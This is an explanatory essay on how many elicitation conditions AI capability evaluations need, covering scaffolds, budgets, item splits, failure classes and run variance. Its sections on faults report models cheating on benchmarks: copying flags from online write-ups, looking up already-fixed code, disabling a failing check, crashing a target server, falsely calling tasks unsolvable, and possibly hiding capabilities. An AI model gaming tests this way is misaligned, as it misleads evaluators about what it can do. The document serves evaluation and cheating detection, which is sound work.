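# How Many Elicitation Conditions a Capability Evaluation Needs

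## What an elicitation condition is, and what a score can show

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, marks the answers and reports a score, usually the share of tasks solved. AI developers run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes run them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and businesses run them to choose between products. The score depends on both the model and how the evaluator set up the test, and a different set-up can reverse the conclusion.

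In an invented example, an evaluator asks a model to write a program that reads a log file and counts the users who logged in three days in a row. Hidden tests decide whether the program works. In a chat window with no tools, the model writes the program in a single reply, and the program crashes because a few hundred lines of the log have the date in a different format. The evaluator asks nine more times, and each new program crashes at the same place. Then the evaluator gives the model a computer where it can run code. The model runs its program, reads the error message, adds three lines to handle the odd dates, and passes the tests. The model is the same throughout, but anyone who saw only the chat results would have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

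The log-file task is one item, and a benchmark is a collection of such items with a marking scheme. A trial is one attempt at an item, so the evaluator ran ten trials in the chat window and one with the computer. A run is one trial of every item in the benchmark. The scaffold is the program that gives the model its instructions, carries out its commands, returns error messages and determines when to stop. A chat window has hardly any scaffold. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write in one trial, counted in tokens (fragments of text, on average a little shorter than an English word). With a very small budget, the model might have run out before it could repair its program.

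An elicitation condition is one complete setting of all this. The bare chat is one condition and the chat with a computer is another. Capability elicitation is the search, after training, for settings that bring out what a model can do. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide of July 2026, elicitation aims at the level of ability relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which is not always the model's upper bound. For example, a bank choosing a customer-service model has little use for the score that a team of specialists could get from it with a month of work.

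### The parts of a condition

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, group the background conditions of a test under the name "operational context": how the evaluator reaches the model, its configuration settings, its tools, its budget and the hardware. For a present-day model the working list looks roughly like this:

- the prompt, meaning the instructions, any worked examples, and the format the answer must take
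- the tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser
- the scaffold, including what it does when a trial outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once
- the token budget, along with any limit on time or number of steps
- the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers or acts
- the sampling settings, chiefly temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token
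- the rules on submission: how many answers the model may hand in, and whether it learns that an answer was wrong

The record should also include who serves the model and whether the developer's safeguards were on, two details evaluators often forget. The International Network notes that providers can offer the same model with different context lengths or with its weights stored at lower precision. Safeguards matter because a refusal looks like a failure in the final score.

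Marking is separate from the elicitation condition, but it can distort the result just as badly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a program that extracts the final answer from a model's reply can give different scores to identical text. Evaluators should therefore choose the marking rule first and not change it afterwards.

Published work often leaves these settings out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for academic papers that evaluate language models and found 18,574. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the model had reasoning turned on. They argue that a capability claim without its elicitation settings is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". That seems right, and it applies equally to high and low scores.

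### Chance variation and under-elicitation

A score can differ from a model's true capability for two reasons. The first is chance. Models answer with some randomness, so ten trials may happen to go well or badly. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this randomness but doesn't remove it, because of effects such as how providers batch requests. The second is under-elicitation, where the condition itself keeps the score below what the model could reach.

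A little algebra shows why the distinction matters. Write *p* for the model's chance of solving an item under the condition tested, and *p\** for its chance under the best condition relevant to the claim. An evaluator who runs *n* independent trials and takes the share of successes as an estimate of *p\** makes an expected squared error of

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*p\** − *p*)²

Increasing *n* shrinks the left-hand term, which is chance variation, but doesn't change the right-hand term, which is the under-elicitation. Suppose the model in the log-file example succeeds 5% of the time in the chat window and 80% of the time with a computer. Ten chat trials give an estimate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A thousand chat trials reduce the standard error to 0.7 points, but the estimate is still about 75 points too low.

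*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports an extreme case. SecEval, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, limits the model's output to five tokens, but the service through which the auditors reached OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests returned error messages, which the evaluation program stored as answers. A step that looks for the letters A to D then found a few of them in the error text. The reported accuracy was 0.3%, compared with 81.4% when the limit was raised to 16 tokens. Repeating the faulty test would have produced the same errors each time and a narrow confidence interval close to zero.

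Anyone who read a single trajectory (the full record of a trial) would have caught that one. Under-elicitation is harder to spot when nothing crashes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million increased scores by 11.7 percentage points on average. This estimate is rough because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. But trials that stop at 1 million tokens look like ordinary failures, and evaluators can tell that some were unfinished only by changing the condition.

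Elicitation can also push a score too high. An evaluator who tries forty prompts and reports the best result on the same items has partly selected for luck. The final score should therefore come from items that were not used to choose the prompt.

### Five claims, and what each one needs

People use capability scores to support at least five different claims, which require different experiments. Much of the confusion about how many conditions an evaluation needs comes from running the experiment for one claim and then asserting another.

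| Claim | What the evaluator varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | Anything that might help, until a condition works | The task, the marking, and the standard for success |
| The model cannot do this | Everything that the people of concern could change | The task, the marking, and the limits on those people's resources |
| The model typically scores X | Items, trials, and details in which ordinary users differ, such as wording | Tools, budget and effort, at the level of ordinary use |
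| The model beats another model | The model; then the shared condition, to see whether the order holds | Items, marking, and either the condition or the effort spent on finding one |
| The model does this dependably | Trials, and the harmless changes that it will meet in use | The exact system that will go into use |

A small experiment may be enough to show that an AI agent can do a task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable manual intervention when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. This single attempt supports the claim that agents can do this with very little help. It doesn't support a ranking of agents, because results may vary more between attempts by one agent than between agents. Nor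 does it show how a typical attempt would go, as Kapoor and colleagues stress.

The claim that a model "typically scores X" depends on which users and tasks it covers. NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of tasks those items represent, and two models can differ clearly on the items without differing clearly on the wider set. The same reasoning applies to elicitation conditions. If customers will phrase their requests in a hundred ways, a score from one carefully polished prompt does not establish the model's typical score across those phrasings.

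Dependability is harder still to show. If trials are independent, a model that solves an item in 80% of trials will solve it at least once in five trials 99.97% of the time, but all five times only 33% of the time. The same model can therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on which figure the evaluator reports. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by researchers at Princeton on NIST's draft guidance, urges the agency to treat reliability as an objective in its own right because accuracy is "necessary but insufficient". An evaluator testing dependability should not improve the elicitation condition during the test, because the claim is about one particular system and a better scaffold would make it a different system.

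### Why success counts for more than failure

Let *C* be the set of elicitation conditions that matter. "The model can do this" means that it succeeds often enough under at least one condition in *C*. "The model cannot do this" is the negation, meaning that it succeeds often enough under none of them. One good result is therefore enough to establish that the model can, but a failure rules out only one condition, and *C* may be very large.

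*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a well-known case. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. The Naptime project then built a new scaffold, and the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The model is now long out of date, but the case still shows that a score under one elicitation condition can be far below what the same model achieves under another, so it should not be read as a ceiling.

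Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all under current methods. They are surely right if *C* contains every scaffold and training method that anyone might ever invent, but few decisions require such a broad claim. They concede that for misuse by humans, evaluators need only consider what humans can get the model to do. It is still hard to show that nobody with certain skills and a certain amount of money could get the model to do a task, but an evaluator can at least write down what would count against that claim. (The concession does not cover a model that pursues its own aims and might use abilities that no evaluator found.) Fifty failures from one weak prompt are little evidence of a limit, but failures across several strong scaffolds are real evidence when plenty of budget is left and every trajectory contains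 the same conceptual mistake.

A success must also be valid to support the claim that a model "can" do a task. If the model in the log-file example had found the hidden tests and written a program that printed the expected answers, it would have passed without doing the task. The International Network lists real cases of models looking up benchmark answers online, disabling failing tests, or finding solution files left in the test environment. A model can also succeed by recalling a memorised answer or by guessing, which gives the right answer to a four-option question a quarter of the time. McFadyen and colleagues guard against flukes by counting an item as within a model's reach only when the model solves it in at least two of five independent trials. A fluke with a 2% chance per trial will turn up at least once in five trials about 10% of the time, but at least twice only about 0.4% of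 the time. The rule will also miss some items that the model can solve but rarely does.

### The same condition for all, or the best for each

Comparing models is difficult because their ranking can depend on the elicitation condition. Suppose that model A solves 60% of a benchmark in a shared scaffold and model B solves 50%. The evaluator then spends a week adapting the set-up to each model, and A rises to 62% while B rises to 70%.

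The argument for testing models under a shared condition is that it leaves nobody room to favour one of them. If each developer tests its own model in its own scaffold, the comparison is between two combinations of model and scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) holds that when the evaluator has not controlled the scaffold, the result supports claims only about the combined system, not about the model alone.

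The argument against a shared condition is that it can favor some models over others. A prompt format that suits one model may hinder another, and the test then measures that mismatch. Budgets have the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues used the same scaffold, prompts and budgets across three generations of models, and found that newer models usually have a larger lead at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks. A small shared budget would have understated the newer models' capabilities, even though it was the same for every model. McFadyen and colleagues state that comparability does not guarantee full elicitation.

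The International Network resolves part of this by holding that marking should always be the same for every model, while prompts and settings may differ if the goal is to learn what each model is capable of. Effort can still be unequal, because a week of adaptation by someone who knows model B well is not equivalent to a week by someone who doesn't. One answer is to standardise the search for a condition instead of the condition itself. The evaluator tries the same prompts and scaffolds on each model, with the same spending limit, picks the combination that works best for each model on one set of items, and reports its score on a different set. It also makes sense to publish the shared-condition scores alongside these. In the invented example, a buyer who must use the shared scaffold should pick A, and a regulator worried about what the models make possible should look harder at B.

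### Whose conditions count

For safety questions, the set *C* depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists three ways malicious users differ: their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in the subject, which helps them write good prompts and judge the output, and their access to computing power. In an elicitation condition, technical ability corresponds to custom scaffolds and further training of the model, subject expertise to better prompts, and computing power to more tokens and repeated attempts. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, extends the list to six attributes, including organisational capacity and time horizon. Zhang objects that developers usually leave such assumptions implicit, and argues that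 evaluators should fix the attributes in advance, much as medical researchers register a trial before running it.

At the low end, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. That could be enough to fund a substantial agent run. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a working C compiler at about $20,000. The novice lacks the skill to build the scaffold, but that barrier shrinks if good scaffolds are free to download. A realistic novice condition would therefore probably combine simple prompts and off-the-shelf tools with a fairly generous budget, rather than just a chat window and a small token budget.

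The set has no clear upper limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question. Company policies tend to state the principle without the details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 75% on this point because it ties elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant threat actors but doesn't specify those resources. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic said that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

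The number of conditions an evaluation needs therefore depends on the claim and, if the claim is that a model cannot do something, on who would be using the model. One condition may be enough to show that a model can do a task, provided the model succeeds under it. One may also be enough to show that the model does the task dependably, if evaluators run many trials and include the small disturbances of real use. Showing that a novice could not get the model to do the task takes a varied set of conditions, but an evaluator can list them in advance and run them. For a state weapons program, evaluators may not even know what the full set contains, because governments keep their capabilities secret. A failed test can then show, at most, that the methods the evaluators tried did not work.

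## Getting one condition to work before adding others

An evaluator needs to get at least one elicitation condition working before comparing several. Suppose a scaffold cuts off the last paragraph of every task's instructions. Ten prompts run through that scaffold will all give low scores, which will look like good evidence that the model can't do the tasks. The evaluator would learn more from an hour of reading trajectories than from the last nine prompts.

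The work usually goes in this order:

1. Divide the items into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, a tuning set, and an evaluation set for the final score.
2. Run the model on the exploratory items one at a time and read each trajectory in full.
3. Run the tuning set and sort the failures by cause.
4. Fix the causes that have a general remedy, run the tuning set again, and repeat until few such causes remain.
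5. Freeze the condition, so that the prompt, tools, scaffold, budget and marking rule no longer change.
6. Run the evaluation set and read those trajectories too, because new items can expose new faults.

The first scaffold can be simple. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a basic loop with three tools: shell commands, Python and submitting an answer. When the record of a trial grew too long for the model, the scaffold removed text from the middle, always keeping the task instructions, the first few actions and the most recent ones. Evaluators should check on the first day which text their scaffold removes, since one that drops the oldest text first will eventually drop the task instructions.

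### Keeping items back for the final score

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting the items into three sets so that the final score doesn't come from items used to choose the prompt. An exploratory set of 2 to 5 items is for trying things by hand, a tuning set of 70–80% of the items is for choosing prompts and settings, and an evaluation set of 20–30% is only for the reported score. The sets share no items, and nobody looks at the evaluation set during tuning. The guide lists tuning and reporting on the same items among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation.

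In a footnote, the International Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. For example, a fault that spoils 5% of trials has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 trials, however large the benchmark is. With 1,000 items, 200 are plenty for tuning, and the remaining 800 give a final score with a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points. Following the percentages would leave only 250 items for the final score and raise that maximum to 3.2 points.

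Splitting a small benchmark can leave too few items for evaluation. Forty items might be divided into 4 for exploring, 27 for tuning and 9 for evaluation. If the model then solves 5 of the 9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 86%, which is too wide to be useful. It is probably better to tune on similar items from elsewhere and keep most of the forty for the final score.

Items that are variants of one another should also stay together in either the tuning set or the evaluation set. METR's 77 GPT-4o tasks were grouped into 30 families, and an evaluator who tunes on one task learns something about the others in its family. A tuning score far above the evaluation score suggests that the condition is overfitted to the tuning items.

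### Three classes of failure

METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them.

A spurious failure has an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks. In one GPT-4o trial, the agent filled a tool call with many blank characters, which broke the call and ended the attempt. A few lines of error handling in the scaffold would prevent this on any task. Refusals and truncated instructions are also spurious failures. An attentive person can usually spot a spurious failure without knowing the subject, and the agent tends to repeat the same mistake in the same direction.

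A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason incorrectly about a difficult technical concept or be unable to use something it read earlier in the trial. Better tools might help, but nobody can say in advance which ones.

When a failure comes from a trade-off, fixing it may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would prevent that failure but cause careless mistakes on other tasks.

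Under METR's procedure, the evaluator removes every spurious failure, including any that first appear in the final test. The evaluator may repair the fault and rerun the task, patch the trial and continue from that point, or count the trial as a success. For real failures, the evaluator makes an honest effort to fix them on the tuning items, then accepts any that occur in the final test. The evaluator can treat trade-offs like either spurious or real failures.

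Evaluators may stop tuning once no spurious failures are left and they have either dealt with every major type of failure, or dealt with the five largest causes and found that new types keep appearing in their place. They should then be able to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. This is a modest standard, since another team might try a hundred ideas and find one that works.

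METR offered all this in 2024 as informed guesswork. It had not yet used the procedure for a full evaluation or shown experimentally that the three classes are natural groups.

### What happened when METR tried the classes on GPT-4o

The GPT-4o evaluation gives a partial test. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed trials, and METR classed 78 of the mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as trade-offs. METR also sorted the mistakes into 17 types. The five most common were bad reasoning, a bad plan, submitting too early, bad code, and misreading a tool's output, and together they made up about 74% of the mistakes. Work on those five would therefore have applied to about three-quarters of the failures, though an evaluator can't do much quickly about the two most common, bad reasoning and bad plans.

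METR then tried to fix one kind of mistake, where the agent jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its earlier reasoning supported. Staff took ten failed trials, rewound each to the point of the mistake, sampled several possible next actions and continued from the first sound one. They repeated this whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten trials then succeeded.

The experiment had only ten trials, and METR chose tasks where it expected such mistakes, so the 40% doesn't generalize to all spurious failures. Still, the result counts against one of the three permitted treatments, marking such trials as successes, which would have recorded ten passes instead of four. In half of the trials that still failed, the agent repeated the same action until it ran out of tokens. Repairing one fault had exposed another, which is the reason to rerun the tuning set after every repair.

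It is also unclear how much the staff helped the agent by choosing its next step. METR argues that a scaffold could do the checking by itself, because GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised the unsupported step in all 20 cases it saw. That seems plausible, but all 20 cases contained the mistake, so they don't show how often such a checker would interrupt sound reasoning.

Rerunning only the failed trials in the final test inflates the score. If a model solves an item half the time, rerunning every failure once raises the score from 50% to 75%. The evaluator should therefore define the faults that justify a rerun without reference to the score, look for them in successful trials as well as failed ones, and rerun all the affected trials. METR's rules deliberately lean towards higher scores to avoid missing a dangerous capability. This makes them much better suited to supporting the claim that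 a model cannot do something than to comparing two products.

Later practice keeps the cycle of reading, sorting and fixing, but starts the sorting with a different distinction. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) separates faults in the environment, such as a missing tool or an ambiguous instruction, from faults in the model's own behaviour. It recommends fixing the environment first in a capability evaluation, because a broken environment confounds everything measured in it. This judgement is easier than METR's, because evaluators can check whether a command was missing, but whether a failure is "real" depends on fixes that nobody has tried yet.

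### Which trajectories to read

Evaluators can read a handful of trajectories in full but rarely thousands. Dubois and colleagues suggest picking some at random and choosing others deliberately to cover passes and fails, long and short trials, items where repeated attempts gave very different results, and items the model should have solved. For the rest, reading the beginning and end is often enough. The table lists signs that an evaluator should read a particular trial.

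| Sign | Likely fault | First check |
|---|---|---|
| "Command not found", "permission denied", timeouts | Missing tool or badly configured test computer | Run the same command by hand |
| The agent answers a different question, or asks for details it should already have | Truncated or conflicting instructions | Print the exact text that reached the model |
| The trial stops in the middle of a step | Limit on tokens, time or steps | Raise the limit on a few items |
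| The agent stops early with most of its budget left | Refusal, or giving up | Read the last few messages |
| A new model handles tools worse than its predecessor | Prompt or tool format that doesn't suit it | Try the developer's recommended format |
| Nearly every model fails the item, or stronger models fail it more often | Faulty item or marking | Compare the expected answer with the instructions |
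| The model solves a hard item in very few steps | Leaked answer or shortcut | Trace where the answer came from |
| A complete solution appears at once on a task that normally takes trial and error | Memorised answer | Change a detail of the task |

The text that reached the model can be hard to recover. Checking the template in the evaluation code is not enough, because parts of the text come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that serves the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where instructions from these sources conflicted.

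### Faults that lower a score

Refusals are easy to undercount. Dubois and colleagues describe an evaluation on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the model must find a hidden string called a flag. They ran ten trials per challenge with up to 2.5 million tokens each, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the low-scoring trials, they found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" and others had stopped halfway.

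A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. A language model therefore read each trajectory in full, since some agents refuse at first and comply later, and chose one of four labels: no refusal; partial refusal, where the agent balks but then makes meaningful progress; indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so; and critical refusal, where it never attempts the task.

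This scanner gave the same label as a human researcher 99% of the time, but checking its labels showed that the definitions were too narrow. Some models had abandoned the task, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or the test computer was broken. Dubois and colleagues widened "indirect refusal" to include models that called the task unsolvable. Such claims are sometimes true, so the evaluator should test the computer before attributing the failure to the model.

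If a model refuses a request, the evaluator can reword it or ask the developer for a version of the model without safeguards. If the refusals persist, the evaluator should report them separately. The International Network concedes that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals. A model may also hide its capabilities without refusing, which calls for different tests.

Degraded serving is harder to detect. Low-precision weights, a wrongly formatted conversation or a bug in the serving software can make the answers somewhat worse while they remain fluent. The International Network advises comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores. With five items, this comparison catches only large faults. If the published score is 80%, solving at most one of the five would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so such a result deserves investigation.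 An evaluator would need around 140 items to have a good chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 70%. A cheap benchmark with many items and a well-established score is therefore a better check on the serving than a few items from an expensive one.

The test items and the marking can also be at fault. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and over-strict marking that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 17% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. They also examined τ-Bench Airline, where an agent plays a customer-service worker who must follow the airline's policy. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then judged the agents' answers without seeing the original marks, and the researchers checked each task by hand.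 Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty: nine had expected answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the marking.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the 50-task benchmark raised the average pass^5 of 13 models (the chance that all five of five trials succeed) from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had under-elicited the models by about half. That conclusion may be too broad. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10, so the faulty tasks had contributed almost nothing to the original score, and removing them was bound to roughly double the average. The old score was clearly misleading, but the new one doesn't show how the models would do on repaired versions of the 25 tasks.

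### Faults that raise a score

A model may have seen an item's solution during training. A high score alone is weak evidence of this, because the model may just be good at the task. Long verbatim passages from a published solution are better evidence, as is a correct answer at the end of reasoning that shows little understanding of the problem. Evaluators can guard against this by altering the task. The talk *METR Updates & Research Directions* gives the example of building a standard kind of language model without division or exponentiation, so that the textbook solution no longer works.

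A model with tools can also find the answer during the test, even if the benchmark is newer than its training data. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, call this solution contamination. They distinguish it from grader gaming, where the model passes the automatic marking without doing the intended task. They count both as cheating when the model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and its implementation. A model can meet this definition without breaking a rule, and NIST says its researchers did not try to judge whether the model should have known better.

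CAISI searched its old trajectories for cases where models had looked up the solution or exploited the scoring. In Cybench trials, GPT-5 found online write-ups of the challenges and copied the flag. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix past bugs in real software, o3 looked up later versions of the code that already contained the fix, and o4-mini disabled a check that was failing. On CVE-Bench, where the model must exploit a specified security flaw, GPT-4o instead kept sending random data to the target server until it stopped responding.

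Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 0.3% of trials on Cybench and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, models cheated successfully by looking up newer code in 0.1% of trials and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. These are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. For instance, every model in its Cybench data tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none guessed correctly. The successes on CVE-Bench clustered in a few tasks whose loopholes several models had found independently, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the successful cheating there.

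Low rates from 2025 may not hold for current models. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is outside the range where METR trusts its test, but evaluators still have to report a scoring decision that changes a result this much alongside the result.

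To find cheating, CAISI had several language models review each trajectory against a list of behaviours specific to the benchmark. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10. NIST reports only detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people then checked the successful cases. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with criteria that flag too much, such as every use of the internet, and narrowing them after reading what the reviewers flag. The reviewers became more reliable when they could compare a trajectory with the intended solution.

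Cutting off the internet stops models from looking up answers, but also from installing software or reading documentation, as a real user's model would. CAISI blocked internet access in coding tests, and allowed package installation and a list of approved sites in cybersecurity tests. It also rewrote its instructions. Under the old CVE-Bench prompt, models were not allowed to look up any further information about the flaw, which ruled out reasonable research. The new prompt allows them to download and inspect the target's source code but not to look up exploits, and they are told that crashing the server by some other route will count as a failure.

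The evaluator still has to decide how to score trials in which the model has already cheated. Suppose that out of 100 trials a model solves 40 honestly, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if the evaluator discards those trials. CAISI suggests discarding them when they are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. Marking them as failures enforces the rules, but it can understate capability, because the model might have solved some of those items honestly without the shortcut. To support a claim about what the model can do, the evaluator should close the loophole and rerun the affected items, including the trials that looked honest.

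## How many times to repeat each item

Running a benchmark twice under the same elicitation condition usually gives two different scores. Repeating each item lets an evaluator measure this variation and average it out. But repeats cost money, and beyond some number the money is better spent on new items. That number depends on how small a difference matters, and on whether the claim concerns only the items in the benchmark or a wider population of tasks.

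### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token at random. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead, so the same input should give the same output every time.

Even when the software always takes the top token, a model often gives different answers to the same item because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 rounds to 101. Providers process requests from many users in batches, and the shape of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. *How Much Determinism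 Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can swap their ranking. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Yuan and colleagues showed in 2025 that the type and number of graphics chips also change the answers and accuracy of reasoning models, even when the software always takes the top token.

Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the model down. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected routines so that batch size no longer mattered, and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the change reduced throughput by about 61% in the original version and 34% in a later one. Only evaluators who run the model on their own machines have this option.

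Agents also vary for reasons unrelated to how the software picks tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list several: a web page changes, a database returns a new row, a tool times out, or the scaffold retries a failed call. A fixed random seed controls none of these. Each difference becomes part of what the model reads next. For example, a customer-service agent that happens to check the account before asking a question has different information from then on, and may decide differently about the refund.

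Even if runs were perfectly repeatable, the evaluator would see the same trajectory every time and couldn't tell from it whether a trivial change would have turned a failure into a success.

### How far the scores move

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between runs on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, its recommended setting and 0, for twelve conditions in total. Ten runs of each condition produced 60,000 trajectories, containing 25.6 billion tokens and 1.9 million tool calls.

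The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the condition. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. These figures are consistent, because the extremes of ten normally distributed scores are typically about three standard deviations apart. If a developer reports that a new scaffold raised the score from 31% to 33%, based on one run each, the difference may therefore be due entirely to chance.

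Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make scores more repeatable. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation was 0.7 points at the recommended temperature and 1.2 points at temperature 0. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures, but DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. An evaluator who used temperature 0 for repeatability would therefore have under-elicited DeepSWE-preview by 11 to 15 points.

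Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where pairs of trajectories first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median first difference was at the 5th token at the model's recommended temperature and at the 56th token at temperature 0. Both are within roughly the first 1% of the trajectory.

One pair of runs shows how such a difference can grow. Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on the task of adding a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched only the file it assumed was the right one. The assumption was correct, but the run inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, and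 solved the task.

Most early differences between runs don't change the result. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only 35 (27%) had mixed results. This share varies widely between benchmarks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, all five runs gave identical scores on 48 of 50 tasks. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) found mixed results on 16 of 32 coding scenarios in five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen as likely to show variation.

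An average score can stay stable across repeats while results on individual items change, because gains and losses cancel. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of models operating particle physics software, repeated 28 tasks five times for each of ten model set-ups. The average score had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, but 49 of the 280 combinations of task and set-up passed on some repeats and failed on others.

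Variation between runs also depends on the number of items. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, ran every benchmark three times, and almost 90% of its results varied by less than one point. But on a benchmark with only 100 questions, the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. The 1.5 points from SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor guide to the variation on a benchmark of a different size.

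### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator runs two systems *r* times each on the same items, and a single run's score has standard deviation *s* for both systems. The mean of *r* runs has variance *s*²/*r*, so the difference between the two means has a standard error of *s*√(2/*r*).

The usual significance test, at the 5% level, detects a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true difference *d*. If *d* were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of them would fall short and the test would miss a real difference half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, *d* has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

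*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*√(2/*r*)

Solving for *r* gives the number of runs per system:

*r* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *s*²/*d*²

With a standard deviation *s* of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs (8.8 rounded up), and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. The table covers the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

| True difference | *s* = 0.7 points | *s* = 1.5 points | *s* = 1.8 points |
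|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

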